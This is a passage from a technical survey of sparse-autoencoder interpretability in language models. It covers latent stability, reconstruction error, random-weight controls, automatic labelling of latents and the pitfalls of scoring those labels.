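Switching off a random set of unstable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

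The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so the latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 shared a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, since there are many ways to choose directions within a plane. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

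### Features with several dimensions

The same difficulty arises when a feature has more than one dimension. For example, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78).

One dictionary could have seven directions, one for each day of the week, and rebuild every day with a single latent. Another could have four directions, pointing right, up, left and down. It would rebuild Monday with one latent and Tuesday with two, at strengths of 0.62 and 0.78. Both dictionaries rebuild the days exactly. The first is sparser and easier to label, but a list of its active latents doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. That information is in the angles between the directions. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work that found this order by examining a whole cluster of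 GPT-2 latents, which together traced a cycle of day names.

Neither dictionary contains the circle as a unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods that look for subspaces (planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) or manifolds, which can be curved, instead of single directions. If the network computes with the circle, for example by moving three days along it, a translator needs to describe a position on the circle. Seven separate labels would name the days but leave out the structure that makes the calculation possible.

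### What the reconstruction leaves out

A label can't describe anything that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this was up to 35 per cent of the variance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into three parts:

error = features not yet learned + dense part + error introduced by the SAE

The dense part is the portion of the activation that is not a sum of a few features. The SAE introduces the third part through its own errors, such as giving a latent the wrong strength, so that part was never in the network.

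The paper separates these parts by training a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. If unlearned features and the dense part occupy their own region of activation space, the map should predict most of their contribution to the error, but not most of the mistakes introduced by the SAE. Tests on artificial activations are consistent with this explanation, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. If it is right, a larger dictionary could remove some of the error by learning more features, but would not necessarily remove the rest. The unlearned features are the most worrying part for a translator, because they could include a concept that changes the meaning of the whole sentence.

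### Controls with random parts

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error, how well people or models can label its latents, and what the latents can predict or change. One way to test these scores is to calculate them for a dictionary that cannot have learned the network's features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such controls. One had random dictionary directions that stayed fixed while the encoder trained. Another let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder's reading directions at random values and trained the rest. The team compared them with ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents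 active per token:

| SAE | FVE | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy with which the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a text's sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also had similar scores for automatic labels, with 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start.

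These results seriously undermine the use of high scores as proof that an SAE has found real features. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, which helps to explain the probing scores. But the trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure.

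The random controls are also partly trained. In two of them the encoder could learn when each latent should be active, which is what an automatic label describes. When the encoder was fixed at random, only about 30 per cent of latents had label scores above 0.7. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that start. Korznikov and colleagues partly answered this objection by raising the minimum similarity to the random start to 0.95, which reduces the second similarity to at most about 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, still not far below the trained SAE's scores.

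The editing results on the other two layers are not very informative. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing should get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores were similar mainly because neither the trained SAE nor the controls could edit the model.

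Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the labels predicted where the latents were active. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

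That control suggests that an SAE can find a latent for the word "tasks" in a random network because the network still assigns the word the same starting vector each time it appears. One SAE found such a latent in layer 24 of a randomized Pythia-6.9B. "This latent responds to the word 'tasks'" is then a true trigger sentence, although the network has learned nothing about tasks. A good label score shows that the label fits the latent, but not that the network learned the concept.

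Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues' result is about average label scores, which hide this difference, so they don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained networks learn.

Reproducibility across runs is a better test than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of latents that recurred across runs fell sharply, although labels for that network's latents could still score highly. Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent's label is correct, but it guards against mistaking latents that reflect no training for learned features.

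### When dictionaries do recover features

The best defence of SAEs is that they can find the right features under suitable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

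Heap and colleagues also recovered known features almost perfectly, using a ReLU SAE on data made from 512 features in 256 dimensions. They needed enough latents and an L1 penalty that was neither too weak nor too strong. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a method that groups latents by how often they should be active. It recovered every feature when the groups covered the true frequencies, and 3.9 per cent of the features when the groups didn't.

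Recovery is thus most likely when few features are active, the SAE allows about that many, the features are about equally common, none of them implies another, and each has its own direction. Language probably violates several of these conditions, and nobody knows how many features are active in a real network. TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where the controls with random parts again performed nearly as well.

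Researchers can also stop reconstruction error from contaminating an experiment. Suppose they want to change the strength of latent i from fᵢ to fᵢ′. Replacing the activation h with a new reconstruction would also throw away everything the SAE missed. They can instead compute

h′ = h + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

which changes the activation only along that latent's direction and keeps the error in place. Chanin and colleagues kept the error in their experiments on first letters for this reason. The method isolates the effect of the edit, but the edited activation may still be unlike any that the network normally produces, and the error remains unlabelled.

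Exploration doesn't require a unique dictionary. If a latent draws attention to a pattern that nobody thought to look for, researchers can test the pattern on the network itself, even if another seed would have produced a different latent. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAEs in this practical way, as do Leask and colleagues. Researchers who want more stable latents can combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after a little more training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

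### Certifying a stand-in

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derived their guarantee that a model does better than uniform guessing, which they call a certificate, from an inequality:

L(model) ≤ L(stand-in) + gap + Δη

L is the average prediction loss on new text. The stand-in is the model running on reconstructions that use only a fixed pool of latents, those active on a calibration sample. The gap is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model running on unrestricted reconstructions. η is the probability that a new text needs a latent from outside the pool, and Δ is the most that such a miss could increase the loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate these quantities on fresh text and add a margin for sampling error.

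The certificate is lenient, as an example with invented numbers shows. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. If the stand-in's loss is 6 bits, the gap is 1 bit and Δη is 0.5, the total is 7.5 bits before the sampling margin, so the SAE passes easily. Yet a loss 1 bit higher means the model gives the correct token, on average, half the probability it did before.

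The later layers of Llama-3-8B were easier to certify, partly because their reconstructions were better and partly because the remaining layers amplified the errors less. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictions and do not address what individual latents mean. The inequality does not depend on what the latents represent, so a dictionary of nearly random directions could also be certified if its reconstructions were good enough.

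## How latents are given names

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions without labels. A researcher can name a latent by reading the passages that activate it, but nobody could do this for all 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, so language models now write most labels.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 and applied it to neurons. They asked GPT-4 to read passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and briefly explain the pattern. Short explanations describe polysemantic neurons poorly. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, used the same approach on latents, which ought to be easier to sum up in a phrase.

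### The standard pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for labelling latents in bulk. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, including both weak and strong activations, marked the tokens on which the latent was active and listed its strength on each. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read these passages and wrote the label. The researchers did not show it any passages on which the latent was inactive, because they kept those for testing the label afterwards.

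Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200, so labelling the 34-million-latent dictionary would cost about $6,800. Scoring the labels costs more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the pipeline on 540 latents and reports spending about $5 on labels and $45 on scoring them.

The labeller's prompt includes worked examples of good answers. One of them has these three passages, with the marked words in bold:

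| Passage | Strengths |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| thought Scotland was boring, but really there's more **than meets the eye** | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

The instructions are to describe briefly what the examples have in common, leave out uninformative examples, and not list alternative interpretations. Paulo and colleagues supply the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". In a longer version with step-by-step reasoning, the idioms come first, and the positive sentiment is added only after a check for missed patterns.

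The three passages also fit other labels. All three idioms contain the word "the", and none is gloomy, so they don't show whether the sentiment matters. Forty passages rule out more alternatives than three, but the choice of passages still affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labeller only the strongest passages for one latent, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages from the latent's whole range of strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the labeller added enthusiasts and the television character to its description. The latent may just respond to the letters "buff", which neither label mentions. For another latent, the strongest passages led to a clear label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles.

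Some latents never reach the labeller. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent were inactive throughout the 10 million tokens. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only about 1 per cent were inactive. The passages are also short, so a latent that tracks something over several pages may show no pattern within 32 tokens. A better labeller would not solve these problems. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by people also scored about the same as Llama's.

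### Labels from what a latent promotes

A label based on the passages that activate a latent briefly states what triggers it, so it does not describe how the latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. It is active wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and these contexts have little else in common.

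Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore gave the labeller evidence about outputs. One of their methods, VocabProj, needs no text at all. A language model's last step compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, so one can make the same comparison with a latent's direction:

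score of token t = uₜ · N(d)

Here d is the latent's direction in the dictionary, N is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and uₜ is the stored vector for token t. The labeller receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. In the other method, TokenChange, the researchers intervene by holding the latent at a high value while the model processes 32 random snippets of text. They then give the labeller the tokens whose scores change most.

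VocabProj and TokenChange take little computation. Collecting passages to describe every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B takes about 140 times as much as VocabProj and nearly 400 times as much as TokenChange. In tests, labels based on passages usually better predicted what activates a latent, while labels based on outputs usually better predicted its effects. Labels based on both did best overall.

Output labels can also help activate latents that a corpus misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built test inputs from the output labels and top tokens of Gemma-2 2B latents that Neuronpedia, an online database, listed as dead. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the latents from the residual stream and 9 per cent of those from MLPs. For example, a line about "player agency" and branching narratives activated a latent whose output label was about gaming and players. Most of the successful inputs were less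 natural, consisting of a start marker and a single token.

VocabProj and TokenChange can describe a latent only through tokens in the model's vocabulary. They would probably do badly on a latent that tracks position in a text, because no particular word expresses position.

### When the labels disagree

One latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary received these labels, shortened here:

| Evidence | Label |
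|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | References to political events and milestones |
| VocabProj | Time measurement, such as days, weeks, weekends and months |
| TokenChange | Time periods, particularly weeks and weekends |

The labels are compatible if the latent responds to reports of political events and makes a time expression more likely to follow. Someone with only the first label would expect strengthening the latent to make the model write about politics, but the output labels suggest it would write about weekends.

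Another latent is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take these two observations together to mean that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a description that neither observation would have suggested alone.

A latent's passage label and its VocabProj label often differ. The researchers compared the two for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed their tests, and judged 41 pairs similar. In 23 pairs the labels described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the VocabProj label was more general, and in 13 the two had no clear relation. Because all the labels had passed tests, careless labelling is unlikely to explain most of the differences. A single short label often covers only a latent's triggers or only its effects.

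### Reading a latent's connections

VocabProj uses a latent's connection to the model's final step. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extend this to connections elsewhere in the model. They compare a latent's reading direction with the starting vectors of all tokens, much as Dunefsky and colleagues did for a transcoder latent. They compare its writing direction with the output vocabulary, as VocabProj does, and with the attention heads in the next layer.

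An attention head compares a query from one token position with keys from that position and earlier ones, then copies information from the positions that match best. A latent can change the query, which affects which positions match, or the key, which affects how strongly later positions attend to the latent's position. Neither effect has to correspond to a word. The latent might help select an earlier position, but a label based on passages would describe the surrounding text and omit this role.

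Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in the Gemma-2 dictionaries qualified, including one that promoted "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. The reading directions in that model showed the opposite trend, with early latents responding to particular tokens and late ones predicting them.

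The figure of a quarter depends heavily on the thresholds. In Gemma-2-9B, the average ranged from 50 per cent with looser thresholds to 10 per cent with stricter ones. A latent can also fail the test and still be meaningful, since a latent for deception, for example, might not favour any particular group of words. The results on attention are more informative, because they identify a role that the other methods don't look for. In Gemma-2-9B, 54 per cent of latents could direct nearly all of some head's attention to at most ten other latents, compared with 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages come from a simulated competition among all latents in the dictionary, whereas only a few are active at once in real use.

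Liu and Deng checked the predictions by removing latents while the models processed text. They paired each latent that their method had picked out for its effect on a head's query with another latent of similar size, active at the same position. In every layer they tested, removing the chosen latent changed the predicted head's attention more than removing the other in at least 93 per cent of pairs. The weights therefore reveal something about what these latents do, but an effect on a head's query is much harder to turn into a readable label than "freezers".

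### Revising a label

In the standard pipeline, the labeller writes one label and does not revise it. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about how the latent behaves, which a researcher can test and revise. They cite 2025 work by Ma and colleagues that uses counterexamples to revise labels. For the idioms label, a researcher would look for gloomy idioms that activate the latent, and remove "positive sentiment" if they found any. They would also look for cheerful idioms that don't activate it, and use those to narrow "idioms". Random passages on which the latent is inactive are of little use, because almost any label excludes them. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from latents with similar directions, since such latents tend to be active on similar text.

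*SAGE* (2025) automates the search with four language-model roles. An explainer proposes several labels from strongly activating passages, and a designer writes new text to test them. The target model processes this text, and an analyser examines how strongly the latent responds. A reviewer then accepts, rejects or refines the labels, and the cycle repeats until one is accepted. Unlike the standard pipeline, *SAGE* can test a sentence that would separate two competing labels but may never occur in the corpus. The tests still examine only what activates the latent, so an accepted label remains a trigger sentence, though a better one.

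### Training a model to write labels

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a latent's label when the latent's direction is added to the model's internal activations. Once trained, the model doesn't need passages to label a latent. It receives a single entry from the dictionary, unlike a verbalizer that describes a whole activation.

The model processes a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, at the last four tokens of the formatted prompt, the researchers replace each activation h with

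h′ = h + 0.2 n d

where d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the activations at those positions. Nothing else in the input depends on the latent. The layers up to this point stay fixed, and training adjusts the later ones until the model produces the latent's existing label from Neuronpedia.

The best version used Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 pairs of latents and labels. Its labels agreed with the existing ones for 56 per cent of 1,000 latents held out of training, compared with about 1 per cent before training. The best 4-billion-parameter version reached 39 per cent, and the best 1-billion-parameter version reached 17 per cent. The 27B version also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer without further training.

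These are clear gains over an untrained model, but agreement is a lenient measure. The language model that judged agreement accepted pairs of labels in which one was broader or narrower than the other, or strongly associated with it. Meng and colleagues had also selected latents with consistent passages and fitting labels, and such latents may be unusual. When they inspected 200 random latents from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, they found no coherent pattern in the passages that most strongly activated 155 of them. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5 per cent of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

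Because its training labels come from passages, the new model also learns to imitate trigger sentences, even though its input is a writing direction. It sometimes improves on the labels. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained model wrote "forever", which was the most strongly activating word in every passage. However, the model also produces a fluent phrase when there is nothing to name. When one direction was reversed, its output changed from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan", although a standard SAE only adds a latent's direction.

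### What the labeller adds

The labeller supplies the words in a latent's label and some of the distinctions the label makes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instruct their labeller to ignore, and not mention, whether the tokens are in several languages. Liu and Deng found a latent that promotes words for "you" or "your" in English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. A labeller following Gur-Arieh and colleagues' instruction might call this latent "second-person possessives" and omit that it works across languages, which may be its most interesting property.

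The prompts also push the labeller towards a single theme. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask for a "cohesive theme" and tell the labeller to disregard noise, while Paulo and colleagues rule out lists of alternatives. These requests are sensible if each latent has one meaning and the examples that don't fit are accidents. But if a latent has two unrelated triggers, or none that a person would recognise, they produce a label that doesn't show this. Paulo and colleagues rely on low scores to expose such labels, so anyone who quotes a label without its score omits the main warning that it may be misleading.

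Most labels are noun phrases, partly because of how the prompts are written. A noun phrase is the natural way to complete "The target concept is:", and a limit of 15 tokens leaves little room for anything else. Paulo and colleagues test labels based on outputs by putting them after "an amplified amount of" in a sentence about a passage, where only a noun phrase fits. Meng and colleagues tried other endings for their prompt, including "The intervention represents:", and agreement hardly changed. But they trained every version on the same Neuronpedia labels, so this doesn't show what labels would look like if the training examples had been full sentences.

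One prompt from Gur-Arieh and colleagues includes an example in sentence form, describing a neuron that detects verbs ending in "ing" and then outputs words about direction or movement. The sentence covers both what triggers the neuron and what effect it has, but it is a claim about the neuron and doesn't attribute to the network any claim about the world, such as that someone is moving.

The labeller can supply a relation between concepts. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", their labeller produced the label "love of coffee". The sum is the same in either order, and neither original label mentions the other concept, so the word "of", which makes coffee the thing loved, most likely came from what the labeller had learned about how people use the two words.

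## How the names are tested

A label is a hypothesis about a latent, and a language model can write a plausible one for almost any set of passages. Each test can expose only certain mistakes. Predicting activations from a label can show that it is too broad or too narrow, but finding out whether the network uses what the label names requires an intervention.

### Predicting activations from the label

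The oldest test is simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons along with automatic labelling. A language model receives the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the unit activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correlation. Predicting every token separately takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually score a label on only a few passages, some that activate the unit most strongly and some chosen at random.

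Paulo and colleagues use two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, in which the judge is again a language model. In detection, the judge reads the label and decides which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. The researchers ignore activation strength in both tests, reasoning that a latent is zero almost everywhere and varies mostly in whether it is active at all. With Llama 70B as the judge, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

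On latents from Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. A typical label is therefore informative, but the judge still gets about a quarter of the cases wrong, compared with half when guessing.

A label can score well on one test and badly on another, which helps show where it falls short. One latent's label described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that marked words such as "is needed" fit this description. But such verbs appear in many kinds of text, so the label did not help the judge pick out the right passages, and its detection score was only 0.43. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge recognised the addresses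 but could not guess which part of each one activated the latent.

Researchers can also use scores to choose between labels. For the latent that may just respond to the letters "buff", the broad label that included "Buffy" scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one about buffers scored 0.74. For another latent, the more specific label did better. The label about food, written from the strongest passages, scored 0.89, and the vaguer one about prepositions scored 0.54. Since neither way of choosing passages always gives the better label, it makes sense to write a label each way and keep the one that scores higher.

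### Well-scored labels that failed

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best labels that Bills and colleagues' method had produced for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fit the label.

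The labels' precision, the share of text fitting a label that activated the neuron, was only 64 per cent. Their recall, the share of activating text that the label covered, was 50 per cent. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, higher simulation scores were not associated with better results on the stricter test (correlation −0.1).

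Huang and colleagues explain how a partly wrong label can score well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The simulation test uses the five passages with the strongest activations, which all contain "2000", and five random passages. The mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

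### Rare latents and false alarms

The same problem affects any test that includes too few of the tokens on which a latent is silent. Suppose a label correctly predicts 90 per cent of the tokens on which a latent is active, and wrongly predicts activity on 2 per cent of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on active and silent tokens, is (90 + 98) / 2 = 94 per cent. In a text of 100,000 tokens, its precision depends on how often the latent is active:

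| Tokens on which the latent is active | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 94% | 98% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 94% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 94% | 4% |

When the latent is active on 1 per cent of the data, more than two thirds of the label's positive predictions are wrong. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active on less than 0.1 per cent of their data, and at that rate nearly all the positive predictions would be wrong. Their tests use 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent. That is a sensible way to compare labels, but someone who sees a score of 0.94 and applies the label to ordinary text will get far more false positives than they expect.

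Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring formulas for this flaw. They started from a correct description of a unit and either removed half of the inputs it covered, which made it too narrow, or added an equal number of random inputs, which made it too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases. When the unit was rarely active, adding inputs often barely changed the balanced accuracy. For a unit active on 1 per cent of tokens, doubling the coverage of a perfect description halves its precision but lowers balanced accuracy only from 100 to 99.5 per cent.

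Five formulas passed both checks, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on half top-activating and half random inputs. Bills and colleagues sampled in a similar way, and Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why labels with very high simulation scores did so badly in Huang and colleagues' test. The flaw was mainly in the choice of passages, so simulation can still be a reasonable test on a representative sample. That sample has to be large, because a small one might contain no activations of a rare latent.

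### Writing new text for a latent

Another way to look for false alarms is to write text that should activate a latent and see whether it does. If text written from the label fails to activate the latent, the label may be too broad, or the latent may respond to some instances of a concept and miss others for no obvious reason.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a latent's sensitivity without using its label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the latent and asked it to write ten similar texts. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

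In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most of those tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of these activated on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't explain these failures. People who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79 per cent of those that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it.

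Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. Absorption is one known cause, but sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption. The true figures may well be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rare or that stopped responding to shortened versions of the original passages. In the largest dictionaries, they excluded 79 per cent of the sample for these reasons.

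For someone using a latent as an alarm, say for harmful requests, the most important test is whether new texts that fit the label activate the latent. This test cannot catch a label that is too narrow. If a latent responds to all cats and its label is "black cats", every new text about a black cat will activate it, so the label will pass.

### Near misses

Passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent are a harder test of a label than random passages. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find such sentences by their similarity to the activating ones. They report that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad, a bias that these closer comparisons expose.

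Near misses also show how vague many labels are. Paulo and colleagues' prompts include the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and their worked examples are inconsistent about whether a defensive end fits it. In the detection example, the correct answer for a passage about a defensive end is no. In the fuzzing example, which uses a different passage, the marked word "end" in "Defensive end" counts as a match. Huang and colleagues had already complained that "specifically" leaves it unclear whether the latent should respond to the general category or only to the case named. They concluded that a programming language might be a better medium for such descriptions. A program would be more exact, but it is hard to see how one could pick out sarcasm.

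When a label names an abstract concept, the most likely error is that the latent responds to a surface cue that usually accompanies the concept. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that other methods had identified as reasoning features. They injected tokens to see whether cues alone could activate a latent, and had a language model search for counterexamples, including reworded reasoning passages that did not activate it. They concluded that, in the settings they studied, an SAE can favour simple correlates of reasoning over reasoning itself. The sparsity penalty is a plausible cause, because a single direction can represent a stock phrase, while the reasoning around it varies from text to text and would need many directions. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in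 Language Models?*, adds that steering with these latents barely changed the model's benchmark results.

### One label for many latents

A label can pass all these tests and still fit other latents equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, all labelled by human experts. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents, at 18 places in the two models. Knowing a latent's label narrowed it down, on average, to the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

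The annotators knew that some of these latents differed. Their notes describe one "plural nouns" latent as active in algebra, another as active in several languages, and others as predicting "are" or "were". Detection can't reveal this loss of detail because it tests one latent at a time.

McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes a latent from its neighbours, the latents whose activity overlaps most with its own. In each comparison, a judge sees one text that activates only the original latent and one that activates only a neighbour, and uses the label to decide which is which. A label that fits both latents equally well will score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes 32 comparisons per latent. McCann has not yet run it.

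The figure of 82.1 per cent is probably a poor guide to dictionaries as a whole. The latents come from a project on circuits, several of them for grammatical agreement, which helps explain why many of the latents concern singular and plural. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often but did not measure them. The count includes only identical wording, however, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. Some collisions are harmless, since a network may well represent the same concept in several layers. But when latents share a label, a name like "the plural-noun latent" does not identify a particular one.

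### Editing a latent

Every test so far has concerned what activates a latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why such tests can't determine what changing the latent will do. Suppose the activations (x₁, x₂) seen in ordinary text are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the corresponding outputs are 0, 1 and 2. The network could be computing x₁ or x₁ + 5x₂, since both fit these observations. But adding 1 to x₂ would leave the output unchanged if the network computes x₁, and raise it by 5 if it computes x₁ + 5x₂.

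In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked most important for the task hardly changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from a probe got the direction of change right for only 17 to 35 per cent of the latents whose removal had an effect. That is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for latents active elsewhere. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activation, were right for 91 to 97 per cent. A researcher who plans to edit a latent should therefore choose it by its estimated effect.

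The edit itself needs care. The earlier formula for changing one latent while keeping the reconstruction error extends to any number of latents. If z is the list of latent strengths and D the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, changing z to z′ gives

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If a researcher instead replaces h with a new reconstruction, the activation also loses the error e. It changes by D(z′ − z) − e, and either part could cause any effect on the output. Suppose the intended edit has length 2 and the error has length 3, at right angles to it. The total change then has length 3.6, and most of it is unrelated to the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest checking for this by setting z′ equal to z. An edit that keeps the error then leaves the activation unchanged, while plain reconstruction can damage the model even though no latent has been edited.

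Keeping the error does not ensure that the edit is specific to the concept in the label, because a large enough change in almost any direction will have some effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore list further controls, such as random directions of the same length, naturally occurring replacement values, and measurements of behaviour that the edit should not affect.

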